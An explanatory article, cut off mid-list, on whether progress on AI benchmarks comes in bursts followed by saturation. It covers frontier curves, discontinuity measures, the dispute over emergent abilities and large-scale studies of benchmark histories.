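# Does progress in AI subfields come in bursts followed by saturation?

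## What does it mean to say progress comes in bursts and plateaus?

Researchers measure progress in artificial intelligence (AI) mostly with benchmarks. A benchmark is a fixed set of test tasks with a scoring rule, which lets people compare AI systems with each other and from year to year. Thousands of benchmarks cover tasks such as labeling photographs, transcribing speech, translating text, playing games and writing code. On many of them, the best score rises slowly for years, climbs steeply over a short period and then flattens near the top of the scale. This pattern could reflect how AI itself advances. It could also come from the way the tests work, while the underlying ability grows at an even pace.

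### A simple test and its frontier curve

Suppose a benchmark consists of 100 photographs of birds. For each photograph a system picks one of four species names, and its score is the percentage it gets right. Random guessing earns about 25. Research groups enter their systems over ten years, with these results:

| Year | Best new score | Best score so far |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 40 | 40 |
| 2 | 42 | 42 |
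| 3 | 41 | 42 |
| 4 | 46 | 46 |
| 5 | 56 | 56 |
| 6 | 75 | 75 |
| 7 | 90 | 90 |
| 8 | 94 | 94 |
| 9 | 93 | 94 |
| 10 | 94 | 94 |

The right-hand column, plotted over time, is the frontier curve, which shows the best score reached on the benchmark so far. A record is a result that beats every earlier result on the same benchmark. The 41 in year 3 is not a record, and neither is the 94 in year 10, which only ties the earlier best. *Universal Dynamics of Punctuated Progress* (Yin and Wang, 2026) defines the frontier after n attempts as max(x₁, …, xₙ), where xₙ is the score of the nth attempt, and an attempt sets a record when it raises that maximum. A frontier curve therefore never falls, and it leaves out the many weaker systems below it.

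A burst is a short period in which the frontier curve rises much faster than before. In the bird test, the frontier gained 2 points a year up to year 4. Over the next three years it went from 46 to 90, which is almost 15 points a year.

### Why a curve goes flat

*Mapping global dynamics of benchmark creation and saturation in artificial intelligence* (Ott, Barbosa-Silva and colleagues, 2022) gives three possible causes for a long flat stretch in a frontier curve. Methods may have stopped improving, researchers may have lost interest in the test, or scores may be near the highest the test allows. Only the last is saturation, where the test no longer separates the best systems. The first two are stagnation, because scores still have room to improve.

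The curve alone does not show what caused the plateau. One check is to find the highest score the test allows, which is often below 100 because test sets contain mistakes. If six of the bird photographs are labeled with the wrong species, a system that recognizes every bird scores 94, and the flat line from year 8 onward is saturation. If all the labels were correct, the same line would be stagnation.

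Another check is to count attempts. Ott and colleagues collected results for 3,765 benchmarks in computer vision and language processing, and only about half had results from three or more dates, so a flat line may mean that nobody reported new results. Yin and Wang avoid this problem by plotting the frontier against the number of attempts instead of the date, so periods without attempts don't appear as plateaus. However, many attempts in a single month can then look like a long plateau.

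Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, compare the leading systems on a single date. They call a benchmark stagnated if chance could account for the differences among the top systems, and saturated if those systems are also close to the ceiling. Suppose the best system on the bird test scores 94 and the fifth best 90. With 100 photographs, sampling error alone could produce a gap of about 7.5 points between two equally good systems at those scores, so the four-point lead is weak evidence that the first system is better. To keep very large tests from dominating their results, Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of questions, here 10, which raises the margin to about 24 points, a generous allowance for a small test. Their index also uses the best score so far in place of the ceiling, so it measures how closely the top systems cluster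 and gives similar results whether they cluster near 40 or near 94. They acknowledge that stagnation and saturation are often hard to tell apart in practice.

### How to size a jump

A discontinuity is a jump above the earlier trend. We measure its size in years of progress at the earlier rate. The frontier on the bird test had been rising 2 points a year, then rose 10 points in year 5, which equals five years of progress at the earlier rate.

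The research group AI Impacts, which has studied such jumps across the history of technology, makes one further correction. Under the rules in AI Impacts' *Methodology for discontinuous progress investigation*, one subtracts the time that actually passed since the last record:

size = (new record − last record) ÷ old yearly rate − years since the last record

Five years' worth of progress on the bird test happened in one year, so the discontinuity is four years. AI Impacts calls a discontinuity substantial if it is at least ten years and large if it is at least a hundred, so this one is well short of both thresholds.

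Because the measure subtracts the time that has passed, a plateau followed by a sudden leap can have a discontinuity of zero. Suppose the frontier had stuck at 46 for five years and then reached 56. The jump would still equal five years of progress, but five years had gone by, so the discontinuity would be zero, and anyone who had extended the old trend would have been right about the date. Later gains in a burst may also not count as discontinuities, because after two jumps in a row, AI Impacts generally treats the faster pace as a new trend and measures later records against that.

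Whether an advance counts as a burst depends on the measure and on the trend line. Nuclear weapons were about 7,000 years ahead of trend in energy released per weight of explosive, according to AI Impacts' *Discontinuous progress investigation* (2015), but there is no clear sign that they were a jump in cost-effectiveness. The steamship Great Eastern was around 400 years ahead of an exponential trend in ship size, but 11 or 13 years ahead of a steeper, hyperbolic one. AI Impacts therefore calls a discontinuity "robust" only if a researcher judged the earlier trend clear enough for the departure to be real. Of 38 trends, 20 had at least one substantial discontinuity, and ten events produced a large and robust one. The group had picked trends that looked likely to contain jumps, so it treats these figures as a loose upper bound for technology in general.

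### Where the idea comes from

The idea of long stability and sudden change has a well-known source in biology. In 1972 the paleontologists Eldredge and Gould argued in *Punctuated Equilibria* against the view that new species arise through slow, even change in a whole population. Fossils seldom show the chain of intermediate forms that this view implies. Darwin had attributed the gaps to an imperfect fossil record, but Eldredge and Gould argued that many of them are real. They proposed that new species form quickly in small populations cut off at the edge of the parent species' range, while the parent species hardly changes. Someone digging in one place therefore finds the same form through many layers of rock and then, abruptly, a different one.

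The dispute over AI benchmarks resembles the one over punctuated equilibrium, since both are about whether a jump is in the thing measured or in the record of it, but the biological mechanism does not apply to AI. The philosopher of science Dresow points out in *Punctuated equilibria in the 1970s* that the theory concerns how species formation looks on a geological timescale, and that popular accounts wrongly link it to explosive events such as the Cambrian radiation. According to the theory, the intermediate forms did exist, but not where a naive observer would expect them.

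Scholars of innovation found a comparable pattern in products. In 2005 Ashish Sood and Gerard Tellis examined 14 technologies from four markets. *Punctuated Equilibrium in Technological Capabilities* (M'Hamdi and Jeong, 2026) summarizes their result: performance improved in steps, with little improvement in between, rather than along a single S-curve. Sood and Tellis later turned this into a forecasting model called Step And Wait. *Predicting the Path of Technological Innovation* (Sood, James and colleagues, 2012) tested the model on 25 technologies in six markets and found that it predicted better than traditional smooth curves, including the exponential curve behind Moore's law. The paper still described earlier research on whether progress is smooth or irregular as inconclusive.

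M'Hamdi and Jeong's own data come from about 1.74 million listings of electronic components. They looked for years in which the frontier of a capability, such as memory speed, rose by more than about 26 percent. Of these advances, 77.8 percent lasted a single year. In three-year windows that began with such an advance, the first year's gain made up 79.3 percent of the total gain on average. Some of that concentration follows from the method, because every window starts in a year they selected for its large gain.

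### Three rival accounts

One account holds that progress really does come in bursts followed by plateaus, as the curves suggest. It predicts that most gains come in a few short periods, that the rate of progress before a burst is a poor guide to the burst, and that the frontier then stays flat until someone finds a different method. Yin and Wang, who offer the most developed version, studied nine domains, from superconductors to Formula 1 racing, including 385 AI tasks. If every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool, attempt number n would have a one-in-n chance of setting a record, and 1,000 attempts would produce seven or eight records. If every attempt had the same fixed chance, records would grow in proportion to attempts. The actual counts fell between these two predictions. The records also came in clusters, and the longer a task had gone without a record, the longer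 the wait for the next one tended to be.

Yin and Wang explain this with two kinds of innovation. A radical attempt starts afresh, while an incremental one changes a single component of the best existing solution. After each successful refinement, the search moves to another component, which gives a new chance of a record, so successes cluster. When the best score is already high, both kinds of attempt rarely beat it, and a long wait follows. A series of programming contests offers some independent support for this mechanism, since entrants set about 2.3 times as many records when they could see the leading solution as when the organizers hid it. But Yin and Wang count records without measuring their size, so ten tiny improvements in a row form a cluster just as ten big ones do. Their result establishes that the timing is uneven but doesn't show how steeply scores rise.

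On the smooth-growth account, capability rises steadily, on a suitable scale, with computing power and time. The main evidence for it is scaling laws, which are fitted formulas that relate a model's error to its size, training data or computing power. The account predicts that new systems will fall close to the line through earlier ones. It can also explain the bird test. Suppose a system recognizes a bird once its ability exceeds the difficulty of the photograph, and most of the photographs are moderately difficult. If ability grows by the same amount every year, the test score will rise slowly at first, then steeply, then level off. A harder set of photographs would show that progress was continuing.

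The remaining account is that progress is a succession of S-curves. A method often improves slowly at first, then rapidly, then levels off as it reaches its limits. *The Sigmoids Won't Save You*, a 2026 essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, uses the airspeed record as an example. Propellers, turbojets and later engines each improved, ran into limits and gave way to something better. The changes from one technology to the next may barely show in the overall record. Between 1903 and 1976, AI Impacts found only one jump in airspeed equal to more than ten years of progress at the previous rate, and it was equal to 19 years.

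For example, if each method adds 1, 4, 4 and 1 points over four years, and a new method starts every two years, the total rises by exactly 5 points a year from the third year on, even though no single method improves at a constant rate. If the next method doesn't arrive on schedule, the yearly gain drops to 4, then 1, then nothing. This account and smooth growth can therefore fit the same past results but predict different futures, because on this account the trend lasts only as long as new methods keep coming.

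Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, apply the idea to language models. Their data are time horizons. A model's time horizon is the length of task, measured by how long people take, that it completes half the time. The evaluation organization METR had found this length doubling every seven months since 2019. Ge and colleagues treat a model's capability as the product of two S-curves, one for the base model and one for its training in step-by-step reasoning. They prove that a product of evenly spaced S-curves grows roughly exponentially until the last one passes its midpoint, and then flattens. A simpler fit of one S-curve to 15 leading models put the midpoint at June 2025, which implied that a slowdown had already begun. Astral Codex Ten recounts that the next model released did not fit that curve.

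Ge and colleagues had said they were testing how fragile exponential forecasts are, not making a rigorous forecast. The miss is stronger evidence against their predicted date than against the S-curve account, because a defender can always say that another S-curve has begun. The account is testable only if its defenders specify in advance which methods are driving progress and where the limits of those methods lie.

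### One benchmark, one subfield, AI as a whole

The accounts conflict only when they describe progress at the same level. Some flattening is unavoidable on a single benchmark because a percentage score cannot pass 100, so saturation there is weak evidence about progress at any broader level.

A subfield such as image recognition has many benchmarks, and researchers introduce harder ones as scores on the old ones approach the maximum. Ott and colleagues show this with CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, in which systems sort small images into 10 and 100 categories. Scores on CIFAR-10 neared the maximum while scores on the harder CIFAR-100 still had room to improve. The subfield has stagnated only if progress has also stopped on benchmarks where scores can still improve.

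For AI as a whole, bursts in different subfields can cancel out. If ten subfields each have one burst a decade, each in a different year, the total rises evenly. A method that helps many subfields at once can still change the overall trend. *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026), by the research group Epoch AI, found signs of this when it compared possible trend lines on four broad measures of capability. On three of them, the best description was a pair of straight lines, one for reasoning models, which train to work through a problem at length before answering, and one for all other models. Reasoning models started with a one-off jump and then improved two to three times as fast as the others. The fourth measure showed no acceleration. The other three lean toward mathematics and programming, where a computer can check answers automatically, so they may reflect a few subfields more than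 AI in general.

Whether progress is steady or comes in bursts affects warning time. Warning time starts when people detect that AI has passed an alarm level, where preparation should start, and ends when AI reaches a danger level, where serious harm becomes possible. If growth is steady, the past rate gives a usable estimate of the warning time, but a burst in the relevant capability could cut it from years to months.

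## How does the choice of scale change the shape of the curve?

A burst is a steep stretch of a frontier curve, and how steep the curve looks depends on the scale of the vertical axis. The same results can form a plateau on one scale and a straight line on another. Simple arithmetic shows how much of the slow start, steep rise and flat top the scale alone could produce.

### Three examples of steady progress

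Suppose a program that reads addresses on letters misreads 20 percent of them in its first year, and its error rate then halves every year, to 10, 5 and 2.5 percent. Its accuracy rises from 80 percent to 90, 95 and 97.5 percent, so the yearly gains shrink and accuracy seems to level off. On a logarithmic scale, the same error rates fall in a straight line, because each halving covers the same distance.

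Which graph is more useful depends on the purpose. A post office that sorts 10,000 letters a day would misroute 2,000 of them at first, then 1,000, 500 and 250. If every misrouted letter costs the same, the first halving saves four times as much money as the third, so progress measured in money has slowed. If the post office wants to know how close the program is to working without human checks, the number of halvings is the better guide.

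A percentage score can also hide steady growth at the start. Suppose that a system's latent capability, an ability that researchers estimate from test scores because they can't observe it directly, rises by one unit a year. A logistic curve, the standard S-shaped function, converts it into a score:

score = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(capability − difficulty))

Here e is about 2.7. A system whose capability equals the test's difficulty scores 50 percent. If capability grows by one unit a year, from four units below the difficulty to four units above it, the yearly scores are 2, 5, 12, 27, 50, 73, 88, 95 and 98 percent. The middle four of the eight yearly steps account for 76 of the 96 points gained. The curve shows little change, then a burst, then a plateau, even though capability grew steadily.

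By AI Impacts' measure of discontinuity, none of these rises is more than about two years ahead of the average earlier rate. That result depends on when the test began. If it had begun eight years earlier, when capability was lower and scores would have been close to zero, the average earlier rate would be tiny. The rise from 5 to 12 percent would then be more than 12 years ahead of a straight trend line, which AI Impacts would call substantial. An exponential trend line would remove the discontinuity, because when capability is far below the test's difficulty, each added unit of capability multiplies the score by nearly the same factor.

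The last example is a task that requires ten correct steps in a row. If the steps are independent and a system gets each one right with probability p, it completes the task with probability p¹⁰.

| Success rate per step | Chance of completing all ten | Average number of wrong steps in ten |
|---|---|---|
| 80% | 11% | 2 |
| 90% | 35% | 1 |
| 95% | 60% | 0.5 |
| 99% | 90% | 0.1 |

Raising the success rate per step by 19 points raises the success rate on the whole task by almost 80 points. The same figures also produce an exponential curve when progress is measured by the length of task a system has an even chance of finishing. That length is between six and seven steps at 90 percent success per step, between 13 and 14 at 95 percent, and about 69 at 99 percent. Halving the error rate roughly doubles the length, so if the log of the error rate falls in a straight line, the length grows exponentially.

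### Floors and ceilings

A floor effect occurs when a test is so hard that it can't distinguish weak systems from one another. A system that gets half of its steps right completes a ten-step task about once in a thousand attempts. On a test of 100 such tasks, it will probably score zero, the same as a system that gets every step wrong.

On multiple-choice tests, the floor is the score from guessing. If each question has four options and systems guess whenever they don't know the answer, the first two scores in the logistic example would be 26 and 29 percent instead of 2 and 5. On a 100-question test, guessing alone could produce either score, so a flat line at the floor is poor evidence that ability has stopped improving.

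A ceiling effect is the same problem among strong systems, and it causes saturation. Plotting log error spreads out the scores near the top, but it can't remove a ceiling that comes from mistakes in the test. If 2 percent of the addresses in the post office's test set are mislabeled, the measured error rates will be about 22, 12, 7 and 4.5 percent. They will never fall much below 2 percent, so the logarithmic graph will bend too.

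### Seven fields in early 2017

By early 2017, deep learning, which trains networks with many layers of adjustable connections, had reached most fields that researchers track with benchmarks. The results up to that point followed curves of different shapes.

| Field | Usual scale | Trend | Jump with deep learning? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chess | Elo rating | Roughly straight, with a jump in 2008 that coincided with better hardware | No |
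| Go | Elo rating | AlphaGo well ahead of earlier programs, but with far more hardware and data | Not clearly |
| Atari games | Score relative to a human tester | Apparently exponential | No earlier trend to compare |
| Image recognition | Accuracy | Jump in 2012, then apparent leveling off | Yes |
| Speech recognition | Word error rate | Jump in 2011, then steady gains | Yes |
| Translation | BLEU, the overlap with a reference translation | No clear trend | Unclear |
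| Other language tasks | Accuracy | Roughly steady | No |

Part of the variety in the curves' shapes comes from the scales. Elo ratings are logarithmic, so a lead of 400 points means odds of about ten to one, and a lead of 800 means about a hundred to one. A straight line in Elo is therefore exponential growth in the odds of beating a fixed opponent, and the steep Atari curve might have looked straight on a similar scale. In translation, human raters clearly preferred Google's 2016 neural system to its older methods, but BLEU scores showed no clear jump.

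The apparent slowdown in image recognition mostly disappears when error is plotted on a logarithmic scale. Accuracy gains had become small by 2016, but the logarithm of error on the ImageNet benchmark fell in a roughly straight line from 2010 to 2016, apart from a sharper drop in 2012. Other image benchmarks also kept improving on that scale, with the possible exception of MNIST, a set of handwritten digits. The best error rate on MNIST halved in about five years after 1998 and then took some 15 years to halve again, so its curve flattens on either scale.

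### The dispute over emergent abilities

The same problem arose with language models, where the horizontal axis shows model size instead of time. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models*, Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so that nobody could have predicted it by extrapolating from the smaller ones. On a test of two- and three-digit arithmetic, OpenAI's GPT-3 scored close to zero until it reached 13 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network), and Google's LaMDA until it reached 68 billion.

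Even the largest GPT-3 model did no better than chance on Word in Context, a test of word meaning, when given a single example. Its developers suspected the model's design was at fault, but Google later scored above chance with PaLM, a much larger model of broadly the same design.

Wei and colleagues recognized that the scoring might partly explain the jumps. If a long answer counts only when every character is right, small improvements don't raise the score until they add up. On six of the tasks, the models were already giving the correct answer a higher probability while their scores were still at the floor. But jumps also appeared on multiple-choice tasks, which don't require a long answer, so Wei and colleagues considered this explanation incomplete.

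*Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) turned that suspicion into a general explanation, using the same arithmetic as the ten-step task. A language model writes in tokens, which are words or pieces of words. If its chance of getting one token right is p, its chance of getting L tokens right is about p to the power L. If p rises smoothly with the model's size, the chance of getting all L tokens right stays near zero and then climbs steeply.

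"Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?" tested whether the sudden jump in GPT-3's arithmetic scores came from the way answers were scored. When wrong tokens were counted instead of requiring a perfect answer, the jump became a smooth rise. When the strict scoring was kept but more test questions were added, even the smallest models scored above chance, so their earlier zeros were a floor effect of a test too small to detect rare correct answers.

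On BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tasks, over 92 percent of the claimed emergent abilities appeared under two scoring rules. One requires an exact match, and the other gives a point only if the model ranks the correct option highest. For LaMDA, the jumps vanished under the Brier score, which measures the squared error of the model's probabilities. Schaeffer and colleagues also deliberately made an ability seem to appear suddenly in image networks whose reconstruction error fell smoothly with size, by counting only the images with an error below a cutoff.

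This is strong evidence that many reported jumps depended on the scoring rule, though Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo did not rule out real ones. Strict scores are still useful, because a bank can't use a sum with only nine of its ten digits right. Usefulness can therefore jump even when the underlying skill grows smoothly. Counting wrong digits gives earlier warning of such a jump, because the count falls long before the sums come out right.

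In the main reply, *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024), Du, Zeng and colleagues trained more than 30 models and plotted their test scores against pre-training loss, the average error in predicting the next token of the training text. On eight of the 12 tests, scores improved from the start. On the other four, which were exam questions and mathematical word problems in English and Chinese, models scored no better than chance until the loss fell to about 2.2.

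Continuous scoring did not remove the threshold on the two exam tests where it was tried. Guessing, by giving each of four options a probability of 25 percent, earns a Brier score of (0.75)² + 3 × (0.25)² = 0.75, where lower is better. Models with a loss above the threshold of 2.2 did no better than that. Below the threshold, performance improved gradually, so the curve changes slope there without a sudden jump. The threshold value also depends on the training text and on how the model splits it into tokens, so other developers could not simply adopt 2.2 as a warning level.

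Schaeffer, Schoelkopf and colleagues (2024) also found limits to what smooth metrics can do in *Why Has Predicting Downstream Capabilities of Frontier AI Models with Scale Remained Elusive?*, a follow-up to the 2023 paper. They studied five model families on 12 multiple-choice benchmarks. On one science benchmark, the log probability of the correct answer closely tracked computing power for about 90 percent of the questions. When they compared that probability with those of the wrong options, the share fell to about 40 percent. Using the Brier score did not restore the link, and using accuracy weakened it further.

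A model's choice depends on the probabilities it assigns to the wrong answers as well as the correct one. If the probability of the correct answer doubles from 5 to 10 percent but that of one wrong answer rises from 4 to 12 percent, the model now picks the wrong one. Smooth progress in prediction can therefore produce irregular test scores.

Such irregularity is common. Lourie, Hu and Cho (2025), in *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks*, re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found smooth, predictable improvement on only 18. The other 28 showed one of five patterns, including sudden breakthroughs, declining scores, noise and no trend. The pattern could change with the set-up. Scores on one commonsense test rose and fell in one study but improved smoothly in another. These results are evidence that improvement is hard to predict, but most of them are not evidence of bursts.

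*Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (Zhao, Qin et al., 2025) trained small models to add numbers of up to 35 digits and tested them on 40 digits. At each model size, it trained 200 versions that differed only in their random starting point and the order of the data. At many sizes, the results fell into two groups, one that had learned to add longer numbers and one that had not. As models grew, the most common result jumped from failure to success, while the share of successful runs mostly rose gradually.

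The two groups remained when Zhao and colleagues used a continuous measure of error. They found a similar split in a language model with half a billion parameters, after they reset its upper layers 80 times and retrained it on a mixture of news and exam questions. In these experiments each model either had the skill or lacked it, but no fixed size separated the models that had it from those that didn't.

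A single successful run is enough to raise a frontier curve. If each training run has a one-in-ten chance of learning a skill, ten independent runs have a 65 percent chance of producing at least one success. The frontier would then often jump while the typical model of that size still fails.

In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) looked for the cause inside models of 14 to 410 million parameters during training. On a task that required repeating a sequence, the probability of the correct token stayed very low and then rose sharply between two saved versions of the model. The jump coincided with new attention patterns, which determine which earlier tokens the model uses for its prediction. When they copied those patterns into the version saved just before the jump, that version recovered most of the missing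 performance.

These models are far smaller than today's leading ones, and a jump during one training run differs from a burst over several years. As with bursts in different subfields, sudden gains in hundreds of skills can add up to a smooth rise on a benchmark that draws on all of them.

By late 2026, neither side's original position had fully held up. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a survey of research on the internal workings of models, concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported jumps but not all, since researchers also see sharp transitions in continuous measures. *Small-Scale Experiments* (2026) finds that well-chosen metrics reduce the irregularity but don't eliminate it. The textbook *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) recommends that, before claiming a jump, researchers use a continuous score, separate easy questions from hard ones, vary the prompts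 and look for earlier changes inside the model.

### Does any scale have equal steps?

All of these remedies replace one scale with another. A more radical objection is that no existing scale measures how much more capable one AI system is than another. Showing that progress has sped up requires an interval scale, on which equal steps stand for equal amounts, as degrees do on a thermometer. A student who scores 80 on a mathematics exam is probably better at mathematics than one who scores 60, but the gap in ability between them isn't necessarily as large as the gap between students who score 60 and 40. Equal differences in benchmark scores likewise don't necessarily reflect equal differences in capability.

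More elaborate measures don't solve the problem, because equal steps on their scales may not be equal steps in ability. Equal gains in Elo multiply a player's odds of winning by the same factor, but they don't necessarily reflect equal gains in understanding chess. Pre-training loss, like a person's reaction time, can be measured precisely and is related to general ability, but nobody knows by what formula.

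The Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) is a single number for each model that Epoch AI estimates from many benchmarks. The spacing between models depends on an assumed logistic curve, and a different curve could fit the same scores but space the models differently. Benchmark designers also aim new tests at the models available at the time. If tests from 2024 onward separate reasoning models more finely than older tests separated earlier models, steady progress could look like an acceleration. The index adjusts for how finely each test separates models, but the adjustment relies on the same assumed curve.

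Treating each minute of time horizon as an equal step in capability has strange results. METR estimated a time horizon of 293 minutes for Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for its successor, Opus 4.6. On that scale, this one update added more capability than the whole previous history of AI. The same increase is about 1.3 doublings, which is easier to believe as a measure of progress, partly because the time people need for a task tends to multiply as the task gets harder. But choosing doublings over minutes is a judgment about what capability should mean, which can't be settled with the data.

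The objection is persuasive against claims about how fast "AI capability" in general improves. It is much weaker against claims about a specific quantity, such as the number of misrouted letters, the odds of winning a game or the cost of a finished job, because people care about the units of these quantities for their own sake.

### What a ranking can establish

If the objection is right and scores can only rank systems, any transformation that keeps the scores in order is as good as any other. Relabeling each score with the year it became the record would then straighten any frontier curve that rises every year, so a burst on a single benchmark would be no more real than the straight line. Other claims don't depend on the spacing of the scores.

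| Claim about one benchmark | Does it survive if scores only rank systems? |
|---|---|
| Nobody has set a record for four years | Yes |
| Records come in clusters | Yes |
| The frontier took three years to go from 50 to 90 percent | Yes |
| Progress sped up after a new method arrived | No |
| The latest jump equals ten years of earlier progress | No |
| Progress follows an S-curve | No |

Yin and Wang's finding that records cluster in time holds on any scale that keeps the scores in the same order. The size of AI Impacts' discontinuities can change with the scale because it depends on the spacing between scores. The 2012 jump in image recognition appears in both accuracy and log error, which is some evidence that it doesn't depend on the choice of scale, but a ranking would show only that a new system had taken the record.

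Some comparisons of speed also hold on every scale. If an older method took four years to go from 50 to 70 percent on a test and a newer one took one year, the newer method was faster. The comparison fails if the two methods covered different ranges of scores, as reasoning models and their predecessors largely did.

Changing the scale also cannot remove a real gap in the results. If training runs end either near zero or near 100 percent and never in between, a different scale can make the empty range look wider or narrower, but it cannot put a run there. The two groups that Zhao and colleagues found are therefore better evidence of sudden learning than a steep curve would be.

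If the alarm level and the danger level are specific tasks, warning time is the time between the dates they are reached, so measuring it doesn't require a scale with equal steps. Estimating it in advance does require a curve, and the estimate depends on the choice of axis. For example, if error rates in successive years are 20, 10, 5 and 2.5 percent, repeating the last gain in accuracy gives a forecast of 100 percent accuracy next year, while extending the line in log error gives 98.75 percent. The next result can show which forecast was better, even if neither axis measures capability in equal steps.

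## What shapes do thousands of benchmark histories take?

It is easy to find curves that fit each of the three accounts of progress, so large collections of curves are better evidence than individual examples. Most studies of many AI benchmarks take their data from Papers With Code, a website that gathered results from published papers, so when they agree, it may be partly because they share a source.

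### Sorting the curves by shape

Ott and colleagues grouped frontier curves from computer vision and language processing by shape. They excluded curves with fewer than five entries or less than a year of history, leaving 1,079 curves from 654 of their 3,765 benchmarks. There are more curves than benchmarks because many benchmarks score systems in more than one way.

| Shape | Curves | Share |
|---|---|---|
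| Continuous growth | 460 | 43% |
| Early rise, then saturation or stagnation | 378 | 35% |
| Stagnation, then breakthrough | 241 | 22% |

A long flat stretch followed by a sudden rise was the least common of the three shapes. No separate group covers the full sequence of slow start, burst and plateau. The algorithm puts each curve in the group it resembles most, so curves with that sequence could be in any of the three.

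To compare curves of different heights and lengths, Ott and colleagues rescaled each one so that its lowest score became 0 and its highest became 1, and gave all of them the same number of time steps. This removes the size of the gain and the time it took, so a benchmark whose best score rose from 90 to 91 percent in 14 months can look the same as one whose best score rose from 20 to 90 percent in ten years. Rescaling also treats the best score so far as the ceiling, so the 378 curves that flattened early come from both tests that systems had nearly solved and tests on which they were stuck far below the maximum possible score.

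Ott and colleagues size individual steps in a similar way:

relative improvement = (new record − previous record) ÷ (latest record − first record)

On the bird test from the first section, the best score rose from 40 to 94 over the whole history. The step from 46 to 56 in year 5 is 10 of those 54 points, or 19 percent, but as of year 5 it was 10 of 16 points, or 63 percent. The newest step on a benchmark that is still improving can therefore look like a breakthrough until later results reduce its share of the total gain. Likewise, a curve that flattened early moves to the breakthrough group if a large new record arrives.

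Missing results are a further problem. Ott and colleagues checked how complete Papers With Code was by reading a random sample of 365 papers from the 7,595 that cited 20 datasets. Fourteen reported a new record, which implies about 291 such papers in the full pool. Papers With Code had records from 95, or about a third. Because the estimate rests on only 14 papers, the true share could plausibly be anywhere from a fifth to a half. Missing records can make gradual progress look like a burst. If the bird test's records of 56 and 75 were missing, a three-year climb would appear as a single jump from 46 to 90.

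The timing of large steps followed no common pattern either. In language processing, large relative improvements clustered slightly around 2018 and 2019, while their timing varied widely across vision tasks. Ott and colleagues conclude that progress on individual tasks is hard to predict and prone to unexpected bursts. They attribute the bursts partly to the tests and partly to real advances in capability. They present their work mainly as a study of how researchers use benchmarks, and secondarily as a study of how capability grows.

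More recent curves are also too short to settle their shape. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) fitted a straight line and two kinds of S-curve to the frontiers of five language-model benchmarks, each with seven to ten points, and compared them using a measure that rewards a close fit and penalizes extra parameters. A straight line did best on two mathematics tests, and an S-curve did best on tests of general knowledge, science and programming. Only the results for the harder mathematics test and the science test were clear. On the programming test, the best-fitting S-curve levels off at 104 percent, which is an impossible score.

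### How many tests have stopped separating the best models?

A snapshot of current scores can't show the shape of a curve, but it can show how many tests have reached a flat part. Akhtar and colleagues took such a snapshot of 60 text-only benchmarks for language models. To measure saturation, they divide the gap between the best and fifth-best scores by its standard error, the typical size of a gap that chance alone would produce. They then convert the result, R, into an index:

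saturation index = e^(−R²)

The index is 1 if the two scores are identical and approaches 0 as they move apart. Akhtar and colleagues call saturation high when the index is at least 0.7, which corresponds to a gap of at most about 0.6 standard errors. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 reached that level, and 14 of those reached 0.9, the threshold for very high saturation.

These counts depend on how the saturation index treats test size. On the 100-question bird test, the best and fifth-best systems scored 94 and 90. Akhtar and colleagues count only the square root of the number of questions, which gives an index of just under 0.9. Counting all 100 would give 0.34, which they call moderate. When they recalculated their results with the full number of questions, the benchmarks stayed in nearly the same order, but only 18 percent stayed in the same one of five saturation classes. The ranking is therefore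 more reliable than the claim that about half of the tests are saturated.

Akhtar and colleagues also found that a benchmark's age and number of questions were the properties most consistently associated with saturation. Of the benchmarks less than two years old, 43 percent were highly saturated, compared with 55 percent of those more than five years old, although this difference alone could be due to chance. Benchmarks with more questions were less saturated, but this is partly a result of how the index is calculated. More questions mean a smaller standard error, so the same gap in scores produces a lower index value.

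Several supposed safeguards against saturation made little difference. Tests with free-form answers were about as saturated as multiple-choice tests. Multilingual tests seemed less saturated than English-only ones, but they were also 16 months younger on average. Tests written by experts were less saturated than others of similar age. Akhtar and colleagues also conclude that keeping test questions private doesn't delay saturation, but they had only four private benchmarks, too few to rule out an effect.

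### When do new records arrive?

Yin and Wang studied how many attempts pass between one record and the next, rather than classifying whole curves. Their nine datasets contain about 6.8 million attempts at 6,729 tasks.

| Field | Tasks | Attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Superconducting materials | 33 | 38,576 |
| Protein structures | 3,644 | 143,343 |
| AI benchmarks | 385 | 10,439 |
| Biomedical prediction contests | 70 | 15,529 |
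| Kaggle data-science contests | 2,067 | 5,792,702 |
| TopCoder data-science contests | 414 | 188,807 |
| Programming contests | 19 | 45,914 |
| Formula 1 circuits | 41 | 589,081 |
| Wheel-building experiments | 56 | 1,400 |

Kaggle supplies 85 percent of the attempts and AI benchmarks less than 0.2 percent. The average AI task has only 27 attempts, which is few for testing laws about what happens after a very large number of attempts. The case that these laws apply to AI therefore depends heavily on AI's resemblance to the other fields.

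Yin and Wang report three regularities in all nine. One is that most attempts fall within a few long waits between records. Very long waits are much more common than they would be if every attempt had the same chance of success. The frequency of waits roughly follows a power law, with a wait twice as long being four to eight times as rare.

Another is that the number of records grows at an intermediate rate, roughly as n ÷ ln n in Yin and Wang's model, where n is the number of attempts and ln the natural logarithm. Going from 1,000 to 10,000 attempts would multiply the number of records by about 7.5. The increase would be tenfold if every attempt had the same fixed chance of setting a record, but only two or three records if every attempt were an independent draw from the same pool.

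The remaining pattern is that records cluster, with long waits tending to follow long ones. Differences between tasks could explain part of this. If every attempt had a one-in-five chance of a record on an easy task and a one-in-200 chance on a hard one, past and future waits would both be short on the easy task and long on the hard one, even though progress on neither task came in bursts.

### How refinement can produce runs of records

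Yin and Wang's model of radical and incremental innovation reproduces all three regularities. It works as follows:

1. A solution consists of many components. Each has a quality between 0 and 1, and the overall score is a weighted sum of these qualities.
2. With a fixed probability, an innovator makes a radical attempt and draws a new random quality for every component.
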